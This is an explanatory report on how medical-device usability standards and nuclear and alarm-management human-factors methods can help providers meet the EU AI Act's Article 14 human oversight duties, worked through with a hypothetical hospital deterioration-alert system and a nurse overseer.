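# Usability Engineering and Human-Factors Standards as Models for Designing Human Oversight of High-Risk AI

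## What the AI Act asks of providers and what human factors engineering offers

The Artificial Intelligence Act, a European Union regulation published in July 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Many of its duties concern high-risk systems, which come in two groups. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the existing product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

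Article 14 of the Act places human oversight duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, assigns oversight to a person, the overseer.

Human factors engineering is the discipline of analysing, designing and testing equipment so that people can use it safely. Makers of medical devices call it usability engineering. Its practitioners developed methods for helping people supervise aircraft, reactors and infusion pumps long before anyone had to supervise a machine-learning model. Article 14 requires providers to solve a similar problem but lets them choose the method.

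A hypothetical hospital illustrates these duties. It uses an AI system to score each of its 500 inpatients every hour for signs of deterioration. Of the 12,000 scores a day, 60 belong to patients who are actually deteriorating. When a score is high enough, the system alerts one nurse at a central desk. The nurse is the overseer and the hospital is the deployer.

### The text of Article 14

In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. This applies especially to risks that remain after the provider has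 met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so oversight supplements those requirements rather than replacing them.

Paragraph 4 names five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do.

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The ward nurse might need to know that scores are less reliable just after surgery, and would need some way to see that one ward's data feed had stopped.
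- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. After a quiet night the nurse may take a silent screen as proof that nobody is getting worse.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools exist. A score of 0.8 could mean an 80 percent chance of deterioration or merely a high place in a ranking.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
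- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state, meaning a condition in which the halted system causes no unacceptable harm. Switching off the ward system takes a second. Whether the halt is safe depends on whether nurses go back to checking patients by hand.

The provider must enable all five "as appropriate and proportionate". A stop button is important on a surgical robot but matters little for a program that ranks CVs and then does nothing until someone opens the list. The article gives no scale for judging what is proportionate. Still, providers would find it hard to use the phrase to avoid their obligations, because paragraph 1 requires that people can effectively oversee the system and contains no such qualifier.

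Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the provider may use either or both of two kinds of measure. Providers build some measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identify others in advance for the deployer to carry out. On the ward, the provider would build in a warning that a data feed has failed, while the hospital would decide how many nurses are at the desk.

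It is less clear how firmly the deployer is bound to do its share. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a 2026 philosophical account, describes the provider as responsible for design and the deployer for organisational implementation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that providers must specify oversight measures that deployers need not put into practice. That is true of Article 14 alone, but Articles 13 and 26 narrow the gap. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions and to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for implementing the measures, so a provider whose safety argument assumes two nurses at the desk must plan for the possibility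 that a hospital will supply only one.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The ward-alert system would probably count as a medical device that needs outside certification, which would put it under Annex I and the 2028 date.

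### Why the Act gives outcomes and no method

Paragraphs 1 to 4 do not specify how a provider should reach these outcomes. They set no test, error rate or minimum time for a decision. Only paragraph 5 lays down a procedure, and it covers only remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

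One reason is that the same article governs both a CV ranker and a surgical robot, and a procedure that suited one would be useless for the other. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that providers have to apply the Act's general provisions in light of each sector's conditions and rules.

The other reason is the way the EU regulates products. Legislators state what a product must achieve, and standards bodies then write the technical detail in harmonised standards. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the standards for high-risk AI, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on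 quality management. The rest, including the standard on human oversight, were still in preparation, and the delay was among the reasons for moving the Act's dates.

Official guidance has not filled this gap. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft guidelines the Commission issued in May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on compliance is to follow. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the drafts, putting a person in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class; human oversight is a condition of complying with the rules.

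In the meantime, Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for providers of recruitment systems. Questions like these can show a provider what it has failed to consider, but they cannot establish whether a tired nurse will notice a missing data feed. That depends on how people use a particular interface, which is what human factors engineers study.

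### Aware of automation bias, or less prone to it?

The wording on automation bias in paragraph 4(b) has produced a legal dispute over what providers must do. The provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system. Read literally, this might require only a sentence in the manual or a banner on the screen. On a wider reading, the provider must design the system so that overseers over-rely on it less.

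Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the fullest argument for the wider reading. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, so earlier law offers no model for applying it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one only to notify people of the bias. But they argue that the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 makes effectiveness the legal standard for the whole article. Making people aware of a bias is meant to help them succumb to it less, so a provider that never checks whether its warning worked makes the requirement meaningless.

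Psychological research on the causes of automation bias supports the same conclusion. Psychologists treat the bias mainly as a problem of misplaced attention, and Laux and Ruschemeier list fatigue, training, workload, task complexity and interface design among the factors behind it. The deployer controls several of these factors, but the provider controls the interface and the instructions, and a warning notice changes only the instructions.

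The wording still supports the literal reading, since legislators could have written "reduce" and did not. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves suggest that the weak wording may reflect how unsettled the science is on what causes the bias in high-risk uses of AI and how to remedy it. They also criticise the Act for limiting remedies to those that raise awareness, which fits poorly with their claim that Article 14 already demands more. They are more cautious in the conclusion of their preprint, where they call it uncertain whether the legislator thought awareness sufficient.

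Countering automation bias too strongly also leads to mistakes. A provider worried about over-reliance could encourage overseers to doubt everything, for instance by having the system cast doubt on its own outputs. Overseers would then reject correct outputs more often, which would harm both the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. On the ward, a nurse taught to distrust alerts may dismiss one for a patient who really is deteriorating.

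Enforcement will be difficult on either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision seldom proves bias, since psychologists normally need many observations to detect it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who review the conditions of oversight, such as what overseers knew about automation bias and how much attention time stamps suggest they gave each decision.

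The wider reading seems better, chiefly because a duty to make oversight effective means little if a provider can meet it with a notice nobody reads. But no court has ruled on the question, and the duty does not apply before December 2027. The prudent course for a provider is to satisfy both readings by designing against over-reliance, warning overseers about it and testing the result with real users. A provider that only prints a warning is relying on the literal reading, despite the experimental evidence on how people respond to automated advice.

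### What counts as effective oversight

The Act uses "effectively" without defining it. The most developed definition comes from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, whose participants included psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and human factors researchers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents the resulting framework, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

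Under this definition, the nurse's oversight is effective if patients come to less harm with it than without it. An override button or the overseer's signature on each case does not by itself make oversight effective. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways of achieving effectiveness, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, so reliably that person and system together may do better than either alone. A provider should know which of these it is promising. A nurse who can switch to manual rounds when the ward system crashes provides handover, but may still be unable to tell a wrong score from a right one.

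Harm is often too rare or too slow to measure directly, so designers also need to know what effective oversight depends on. For monitoring, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer has the relevant information, can detect it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer can act and whether a workable action exists at that moment. A 2026 commentary by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, summarised in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), similarly groups the Act's requirements for effective oversight around the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. These conditions are easier to inspect than harm, but a system could meet all of them on paper without improving patients' outcomes.

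How much harm reduction is enough remains an open question. The Dagstuhl definition uses the word "sufficiently" for the required amount. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) requires an overseer to be in a position to reduce risk "substantially", and acknowledges that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough".

Baum and Laux's paper is more useful for distinguishing oversight of a system from participation in its decisions, which can be confused. They base the distinction on causation. A person is a gate if nothing happens until they act. A loan officer who must approve every loan is a gate, and so is part of the process that produces the decision. If the system produces its outputs anyway and a person can prevent or change them, that person is a switch. On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, the line falls between a computer that acts once the human approves and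 one that gives the human limited time to veto. On their account, an overseer is a switch who has been systematically prepared and equipped to intervene. A clerk whose approval is required, but who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without looking, is therefore a necessary part of the process but not an overseer.

One person may hold both roles, as the nurse does in the ward example. The system issues alerts without her, and she oversees it because she can dismiss an alert or report that the scores look wrong. But if no doctor comes unless she calls, she also helps decide whether the patient is treated. Baum and Laux warn that an overseer who holds both roles loses critical distance. They recommend adding an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation, or designing the system to show when the operator disagrees with an independent benchmark. Their taxonomy is stricter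 than the Act, which they do not set out to interpret. Article 14(4)(b) expressly refers to systems that give information or recommendations for decisions people then take, so the Article plainly covers deciders as well. The distinction is still useful in design, because someone who must act on every case needs different displays and a different amount of time from someone who must notice the rare bad one.

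### Three engineering traditions

Medical device usability engineering aims to prevent use errors, which are acts or omissions by a user that lead to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. For example, a nurse might enter 50 millilitres an hour on an infusion pump when the prescription was for 5.0, and a usability engineer would ask what about the keypad or display made the slip easy. The main standard, IEC 62366-1, gives manufacturers a process for analysing, specifying, developing and evaluating the usability of a device as it relates to safety (IEC, 2015). The 2015 edition, which replaced one from 2007, ties that process to ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It covers normal use, including both correct use and use errors. Manufacturers can also use it to help identify the risks of abnormal use, but not to assess or mitigate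 them. A wrong score from an AI system on the ward does not fit this process well, because the system is working as built and the nurse is using it correctly. Such a model error becomes a matter for usability engineering only when one asks whether the nurse could have caught it.

Human factors design of cockpits and control rooms began with the study of pilots who operated the wrong control or misread an instrument. In 1947 the American psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 accounts of "pilot error" in handling aircraft controls and found that in about half of them the pilot had confused one control with another. Where two identical levers sat side by side, better training could do little to prevent such errors, but changing the levers could. In control rooms, the danger was more often that operators misunderstood what the plant was doing. During the accident at the Three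 Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped for more than two hours. A light on the panel showed that the valve had received the command to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Designers in this tradition try to prevent such misunderstandings by displaying the actual state of the process and arranging information around the decisions operators have to make.

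Industrial alarm management is the youngest of the three, and it responds to a problem that computers made worse. On old control panels, every alarm needed its own wiring and space, so engineers limited how many they installed. Software made alarms easy to add, and plants accumulated thousands. British safety investigators found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the July 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The industry body EEMUA published its guide to alarm systems in 1999, and American and international standards followed. The guide and standards aim to keep operators from missing the signal that matters among many that do not. They strictly define an alarm as a signal telling a person of a condition that needs a timely response, so a signal that requires no action should not be an alarm.

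### What the traditions take for granted

Different industries developed these methods after different accidents, but the methods share assumptions, and each assumption is harder to rely on when a system has learned its behaviour from data.

Human factors methods assume that an analyst can list what the machine does. An infusion pump has a finite set of functions, and an engineer can write down every task a nurse performs with it. The ward-alert system appears to fit this assumption, since it only produces scores and alerts. The assumption fails for a general-purpose assistant that drafts letters, searches records and places orders on request.

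Human factors methods depend on people being able to describe failures in advance. An engineer can ask how each component might fail, such as a valve sticking or a sensor drifting, and what the operator would then see. But a learned model may work well for most patients and badly for a group that nobody thought to examine, even though no component is broken.

They assume that a device will behave the same way on the ward a year later as it did in the test laboratory. Gaube and colleagues count the loss of this regularity among the main difficulties of monitoring AI. They note that AI signals are often probabilistic, while those of older automation were deterministic, that the signals may drift over time, and that some appear only when somebody aggregates many cases.

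Human factors methods also assume that someone knows the correct response. A well-designed alarm corresponds to an action that the operator ought to take. For decisions about people, there may be no agreement on the right action. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider declares its system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's own test by one candidate. The deployer may still judge the selection fair, and EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics, may not support either judgment.

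None of these assumptions was wholly true even of the older machines. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can foresee and leave the rest to the operator, often after long stretches without practice. Engineers in the three traditions therefore have decades of experience with surprises, but they could treat them as exceptions to a specification, whereas nobody has written a full specification of a learned model's behaviour.

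## Specifying the overseer's job and finding the ways it can fail

Although a provider cannot fully specify how a learned model will behave, it can specify who will oversee the model, what they must notice, how they can respond and what else will compete for their attention. Engineers can then go through the overseer's job task by task and ask how each one could go wrong. Nuclear plant designers and medical device makers have established procedures for this work, which are good at finding the overseer's mistakes but much weaker at finding the model's.

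### Dividing the work between people and machine

Nuclear designers start human factors work before they draw any screens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews this work against a guide numbered NUREG-0711. The NRC expects the applicant to list the functions the plant must perform and then allocate each one to people, automation or both. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation*, a paper on nuclear plants, traces this practice to a method the NRC published in 1983 to make allocation "orderly" and "rational".

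A function here is a purpose, such as removing heat from the reactor, rather than a piece of equipment. More than one combination of pumps and valves might perform it. For each high-level function, the applicant identifies what it is for and which signs would show that it is needed, available, operating, achieving its purpose and ready to stop. For example, operators can see that the function is achieving its purpose if the water level in the reactor vessel is returning to normal.

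Only then does the designer choose a level of automation. NUREG-0711 distinguishes five:

- manual control;
- shared operation, in which automation handles some aspects of a function and people handle the others;
- operation by consent, in which automation takes over when people direct it to;
- operation by exception, in which automation runs by itself except in predefined situations that need a person;
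- fully automatic operation.

Short response times, constant repetition and the need for very precise control favour automation. If someone must act within seconds of a pump stopping, the operators will probably be too slow. The need for knowledge and judgement favours people. The NRC also accepts leaving work to people because they may otherwise become bored or lose track of a situation they might have to take over.

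On the ward, the main function is to find deteriorating patients early enough to treat them. A computer is well suited to checking 500 sets of measurements every hour. Someone who can read the chart and ring the ward has to decide whether a patient with a high score needs a doctor or is just breathless after physiotherapy. A provider might therefore let the system score patients and send alerts on its own, and leave the response to the nurse.

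Two other parts of the guide matter more for oversight than the choice of level. The applicant must count the duties that automation itself creates for people, which are monitoring it, detecting when it degrades or fails, and taking over. The applicant must also add up everything it has allocated to people, because duties that are reasonable one at a time can interfere with each other. On the ward, "monitor the scores" cannot mean checking each one, because at 500 scores an hour the nurse would have about seven seconds for each and no time for the alerts. The provider has to give her a feasible duty, such as watching for data feeds that have stopped and reviewing a sample of scores. It must then allocate the search for missed patients to somebody else, most plausibly the ward nurses who take observations.

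The NRC's list of signs also reveals a weakness of learned models. Arriving data and fresh scores show that the ward system is available and operating, but it is much harder to show that the system is achieving its purpose. If a deteriorating patient and a healthy one both have low scores, they look the same on the screen, and the desk has no equivalent of the water level to tell them apart. Staff discover the error hours later, when the patient is obviously ill.

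### From the use specification to the scenarios worth testing

IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, starts later, when the manufacturer already has a device in mind. Its analysis has five steps, which the manufacturer may repeat or reorder. They run alongside ISO 14971, the risk management standard, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The usability engineers work out how use of the device could lead to harm, and their findings go into the wider risk analysis.

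The manufacturer begins with a use specification, which IEC requires to cover the medical indication, the patients, the part of the body involved, the users, the environment and the operating principle. It also feeds into the statement of intended use that ISO 14971 requires. A use specification for the ward-alert system might read as follows (the part of the body does not apply).

- Indication: detecting deterioration in hospital inpatients, so that staff can examine them sooner.
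- Patients: adult inpatients, 500 of them in this hospital.
- Users: a registered nurse with ward experience and half a day's training on the system, but no training in statistics. Technicians who maintain the data feeds are users too.
- Environment: a central desk, staffed day and night by one person on a twelve-hour shift, who also answers the telephone and helps to find beds.
- Operating principle: a model trained on the records of past patients turns each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a score between 0 and 1 every hour. A score above a set threshold produces an alert. Some scores will be wrong.

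The environment entry often gets too little care. The 2020 amendment to the standard, which Europe adopted as CENELEC's *Medical devices* (2020), added social conditions to this entry, including whether people work alone or in a team, how calm the place is, how stressed they are and how long their shifts last. For someone watching a screen where little usually happens, these conditions probably matter more than the lighting.

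Next, the manufacturer identifies the features of the interface that could affect safety and the use errors that could arise from them. ISO 14971 covers this work under characteristics related to safety (clause 5.3 of the 2019 edition), and a companion report lists questions to prompt the analysts. On the ward system, the relevant features would include how the screen displays the score, orders the alerts and marks old data, and what happens after one click on "dismiss".

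The third step, under clause 5.4 of ISO 14971, is to identify known and foreseeable hazards and hazardous situations. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which somebody is exposed to it. Much of this information already exists. The US FDA's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) points manufacturers to complaint files, incident databases, recalls, and the trainers and sales staff who hear what goes wrong. The NRC similarly expects applicants to study predecessor plants and interview their operators, including about failures of displays and automation. An AI provider can use similar sources. Experience with an earlier model may show how nurses misread scores, but it is a poor guide to which patients a retrained model will get wrong.

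The manufacturer then describes hazard-related use scenarios. A use scenario is a specific sequence of tasks that a specific user performs in a specific environment, together with the device's responses. It is hazard-related if it could lead to a hazardous situation or to harm. Here is one for the ward:

> At four in the morning, nine hours into her shift, the nurse is on the phone about a bed when the system raises an alert for a patient on Ward 6. A second alert arrives and pushes the first one down the list, out of sight. She deals with the second alert, sees nothing else at the top of the screen and goes back to the phone. Nobody examines the patient on Ward 6 for two hours.

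"Nurse fails to respond to alert" would describe the same event, but without the detail that designers need to decide what to change and testers need to stage the scenario.

Finally, the manufacturer selects the scenarios for summative evaluation, the final test with users. It may include all of them or choose a subset based on how severe the harm could be. The FDA considers severity the better guide because the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and many use errors surprise analysts when they first watch people use the device. OpenRegulatory's *List of Hazard-Related Use Scenarios*, a template for software makers, suggests three to ten scenarios as a rule of thumb. That may be enough for an app with a few functions, but it looks low for the ward system, where the consequences of any lapse by the nurse depend on whether the score is right or wrong.

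### Perception, cognition and action

Manufacturers commonly use task analysis to find use errors. In the version the FDA describes, analysts break the use of a device into a sequence of tasks and ask what the user must perceive, work out and physically do in each. The underlying model is a loop in which the device presents information, the user perceives it, interprets it, decides and acts, and the device responds with new information.

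The FDA's example is a hand-held blood glucose meter. The user inserts a test strip, lances a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do. Someone might misread the number because the display is dim, which is an error of perception. They might read it correctly but not realise that it is dangerously low, which is an error of cognition. They might also understand the meter but fumble the strip, which is an error of action. These errors need different remedies, since larger digits won't help a person who does not know what the number means.

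For every task, the analysts ask which errors are possible, what circumstances would provoke them, what harm could follow, and how to make the errors rarer or the harm milder. They can organise the answers using failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from each task to the harm an error could cause, or fault tree analysis, which works back from the harm to everything that could have caused it. Fault tree analysis has an advantage for oversight because a team that starts from "a deteriorating patient goes untreated" will eventually find ways this could happen even though the nurse did nothing wrong, which a team that starts from the nurse's tasks may never find.

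When an alert appears on the ward, the nurse has to notice it, see which patient it concerns, read the score, compare it with the chart, decide whether it is credible, and then call the ward or dismiss the alert. The table lists five ways this can fail.

| Failure | Stage | Likely cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse does not see an alert | Perception | A newer alert pushes it off the screen while she is on the telephone | Keep every unanswered alert in view; pass it to a second person after a set time |
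| She misreads the score | Cognition | 0.8 looks like an 80 percent chance but is only a place in a ranking | Show a checked probability, or show the rank and label it as one |
| She dismisses a correct alert | Cognition | Most of the night's alerts were false, and the chart beside this one is six hours old | Cut false alerts; show current vital signs and their trend next to the score |
| She sends help to the wrong patient | Action | Two patients share a surname, and the ward's number is on another screen | Let her call from the alert itself, with the patient's identity and bed attached |
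| She accepts a wrong score | None: she perceives, reasons and acts as the provider intended | The model learned from few patients like this one, and nothing on the screen hints at it | Improve the model; add fixed vital-sign limits that raise an alert whatever the score; keep routine rounds |

A dismissed alert is harder to analyse than a mistyped number. If a nurse mistypes the rate on an infusion pump, anyone can see the error by comparing the rate with the prescription. If she dismisses an alert, whether she was right depends on whether the alert was false, and perhaps nobody knows that at the time. Analysts therefore have to judge her decision by the information she had as well as by the outcome.

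### Why a warning in the manual comes last

IEC 62366-1 ranks the available controls, following clause 7.1 of ISO 14971. As CENELEC's text of the 2020 amendment has it, the manufacturer must use one or more of these options, in this order of priority:

1. inherently safe design and manufacture;
2. protective measures in the device itself or in the manufacturing process;
3. information for safety and, where appropriate, training for users.

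Article 9 of the AI Act sets nearly the same order for high-risk systems. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then mitigate and control those that remain. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them.

The misread score shows the reasoning behind the ranking. If the screen no longer displays a number that looks like a probability, the nurse cannot misread the score as one, however tired she is. If the number stays, the software could open the patient's vital signs before letting her dismiss a high-scoring alert, which would catch some of the misreadings. A sentence in the manual explaining that the score is not a probability works only if she has read it and remembers it when she sees the score. The FDA likewise says that changing a device's design is usually more effective than revising the labelling or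 training, because a label may not be at hand and training depends on memory.

A provider that relies on a warning in the manual must therefore be able to explain why it could not reduce the risk by design. It must also evaluate the warning. IEC 62366-1 requires a manufacturer that uses safety information as a risk control to establish that the intended users can perceive and understand it, and that it supports correct use in the intended environment. A warning deep in a manual that no desk nurse has ever opened is unlikely to meet that requirement.

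Printing "always assess the patient independently" does not let a provider treat every nurse who trusted a score as an abnormal user. IEC classes conscious disregard of safety information as abnormal use, which the usability process does not require manufacturers to control through the interface. But abnormal use must be both deliberate and beyond any further reasonable means of control through the interface. A nurse who gradually comes to rely on the scores is not deliberately disregarding the instruction, and if a better display would have helped her, the provider still had a reasonable means of control. Article 14 also expressly covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

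The ranking also matters for the legal dispute over automation bias. Even if courts decide that enabling overseers "to remain aware" of the bias requires only a notice, Article 9 would still give the provider a separate reason to look for a design solution first.

### When correct use does not reveal the error

Suppose that at two in the morning the ward system gives a man with early sepsis a score of 0.1, and no alert appears. The nurse follows the instructions, which call for no action without an alert. By breakfast the man needs intensive care.

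It is hard to call this a use error under IEC's definitions, because a note to the definition of use error excludes unexpected results that come from a malfunction. The FDA likewise excludes results that device failure alone caused. Yet the system did not malfunction in the ordinary sense either. It made a model error by missing a patient, and the provider had stated that the system would miss some.

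The standard can be read to cover such cases, but a team that works through the nurse's tasks in order will have no entry for the man with sepsis, because his case never gave her a task. The standard's scope includes correct use as well as use errors. Its definition of a hazard-related use scenario says only that one can "often" involve a use error, so a manufacturer may write one in which the nurse does everything right and the patient still comes to harm. The FDA's guidance also covers hazards that combine device failure and use. But the IEC definition leaves out device failures that no use error caused, and the second step of the analysis tells manufacturers to look for use errors.

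The gap matters because IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the consolidated edition of the standard, grants manufacturers who comply a presumption that their device's usability is acceptable as far as safety is concerned, unless objective evidence shows otherwise. A provider could earn that presumption without analysing silent misses, which may be its system's most dangerous failure.

Whether accepting a model error counts as a use error also depends on how the provider has described the job. If the provider instructs the nurse to compare every alert with the patient's vital signs, accepting a wrong high score without checking them is a use error that the team can analyse. If the provider instructs her simply to act on alerts, the same behaviour is correct use. A provider could exploit this by describing the job so narrowly that there are few use errors to find, or so broadly, as in "verify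 all scores", that every model error becomes the nurse's fault.

Analysts can guard against both by asking, for each kind of model error, what the overseer could see, hear or look up at that moment that would be different if the output were right. If a dead data feed caused the error, the time of the last measurement would differ, so a designer can display it prominently. If the model underestimates the risk to patients on beta blockers, which can keep the heart rate down even as a patient deteriorates, a note of the drug beside the score might prompt the nurse to doubt it. If nothing would differ, no display at the desk will help the nurse, and the control has to be in the model, a second detector or the ward rounds.

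Model errors are easier to deal with than use errors in one respect, because a provider can estimate their frequency from test data. Suppose the model gives reassuring scores to 6 of the day's 60 true cases, and staff on ward rounds catch 4 of them in time. Two patients a day then go unnoticed for too long. The provider could reduce that to one by halving the model's misses or by getting staff to catch five of every six. It can measure the model's misses on patient records, but it can learn how many of them staff catch only by studying people. The two figures are also likely to be linked. Patients whom the model misses may have unusual symptoms that staff miss too, and staff may look less carefully once they know that a system is monitoring patients. A provider that estimated the staff's catch rate on ordinary patients, before installing the system, would therefore probably overestimate it.

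When the hazard is a model error, a more accurate model is safer design, and a fixed limit on blood oxygen that raises an alert whatever the score is a protective measure. Telling a nurse to watch for wrong scores is information and training, which ranks lowest among the controls. Human oversight is therefore a weak control when it consists only of an instruction to be vigilant, and it becomes stronger when the provider builds something that reveals the error. Emergo by UL, a human factors consultancy, mentions one such measure in its account of the FDA's expectations for AI software. The device displays its confidence in each output, and users must check the output when confidence falls below a threshold. This helps with low-confidence errors, but it would not help the man with sepsis if the model gave him a wrong score with high confidence.

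Before the AI Act existed, Strigini and Gadala (2020) described a broader version of this problem in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, a review of the IEC 62366 and IEC 60601 families of standards. They thought it plausible that these had made patients safer, but argued that the standards concentrate on the interface, such as whether users can hear an alarm, at the expense of other human factors. How well people use a device's advice also depends on the accuracy of its algorithm and how users adapt to the device. Strigini and Gadala cite a 2014 review suggesting that a subset of such problems affected as much as 6 to 11 percent of user decisions. This is evidence that the problems are common, but it is less reliable as an estimate of their frequency on any given ward because it predates today's systems and covers only some of the problems.

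EMPIANA's *UUX für AI-fähige Medizinprodukte* (2026), a set of slides for German usability specialists, acknowledges that AI devices are no longer predictable but holds that the familiar methods still largely work for AI results. Testers show a user the result, watch how they interpret it, record the errors and interview them about the causes. The interviews matter more than before because testers need to find out how users reasoned. This is convincing for results that somebody has to interpret, since testers can plant a wrong score and see who questions it. It is less convincing for silent misses, where nothing prompts the nurse to interpret anything.

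### Four proposed repairs

Four documents, one still a draft, adapt the medical device methods to AI. They differ mainly in whether they start from the user's tasks or from the model's errors.

*Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024) is a position paper that starts from the user, written by specialists from Siemens Healthcare, Philips Healthcare, Stryker, the Johner Institut and Benkana Interfaces. It keeps the IEC 62366-1 process, identifies the features of AI that can affect safe use, and turns the result into a step-by-step guide. It is probably the least disruptive of the four for a manufacturer that already has a usability file. But the guide covers "use-related risks", so a provider still has to decide whether a silent miss counts as one.

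The planned IEC TS 62366-3 would provide official guidance along similar lines. The proposal IEC put out for comment describes IEC 62366-1 as technology-agnostic, and the new document is meant to explain how to apply that standard to AI devices. It would contain no requirements and is not intended for regulatory use. Progress has been slow. IEC approved a working draft for registration as a committee draft in June 2025 and scheduled the committee draft itself for 25 September 2026. DIN, the German standards body, began its own project on that draft on 3 August 2026. National committees comment on the text at the committee-draft stage and can still change it, so providers should not base a safety argument on it yet.

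ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), better known as ISO/TS 24971-2, starts from the model. Published in June 2026, it gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, but it doesn't cover those that use language models or generative AI. Risk managers consider what could go wrong with a device, whatever the cause, so their analysis routinely includes wrong scores. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review of the published text, calls a 15-row table the most useful part of the guidance. The table runs from hazards through foreseeable sequences of events and hazardous situations to harms and possible controls, and it covers overtrust as well as bias and overfitting. One row can therefore include both a model error and the nurse's subsequent failure to catch it. The final draft that ISO put to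 the vote also recommended that the risk team include usability engineers trained in how transparency and explainability affect the way people use a device.

The specification does not add requirements to ISO 14971, and NSF finds that it names hazards without developing ways to measure them. It also assumes that somebody can establish the right answer for each case. This can be hard even on the ward, because prompt treatment can prevent the deterioration that would have proved an alert correct.

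The fourth document has the widest view of the user. Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published a practical guide in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026, which their university summarises in TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026). It identifies seven risks:

- users misunderstand outputs, partly because the system is opaque;
- they trust the system too much or too little;
- they adopt its recommendations uncritically (automation bias);
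- they lose skills;
- they suffer stress from the technology;
- they extend the device to purposes beyond the original one, which the researchers call indication creep;
- they make errors when the system changes or has several operating modes.

Several of these develop over months, so a task analysis of a single alert would miss them. A nurse who loses the habit of judging patients without a score makes no identifiable error on any one night. The guide recommends monitoring how people use the device after it reaches the market, telling users about changes and providing a safe fallback if the system fails. It also recommends stating which tasks belong to people and which to the system. That would give medical device work something like the NRC's function allocation, which is not a separate step in IEC 62366-1. The researchers based the guide on existing standards, published studies and discussions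 with experts, and have not yet tried it on real devices. TU Dresden says pilot applications are the next step, so the case for the guide rests on expert judgement and not on any measured reduction in harm.

A provider can combine the four. ISO/TS 24971-2 is the best place to begin, because its hazard table includes model errors from the start, and the provider can fill in the details from its own test data. The provider can then ask whether the overseer would be able to notice each error, and how. If the overseer could notice it, the steps of IEC 62366-1 apply as usual, and the 2024 position paper can help with them. Otherwise, the provider has to return to the allocation of functions and give the job of catching the error to someone or something else. For the man with sepsis, that means the ward rounds. The provider's safety argument would then depend on rounds it does not control, and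 a hospital that had just bought an automatic monitoring system might well cut them.

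## Designing displays and controls with rules from cockpits and control rooms

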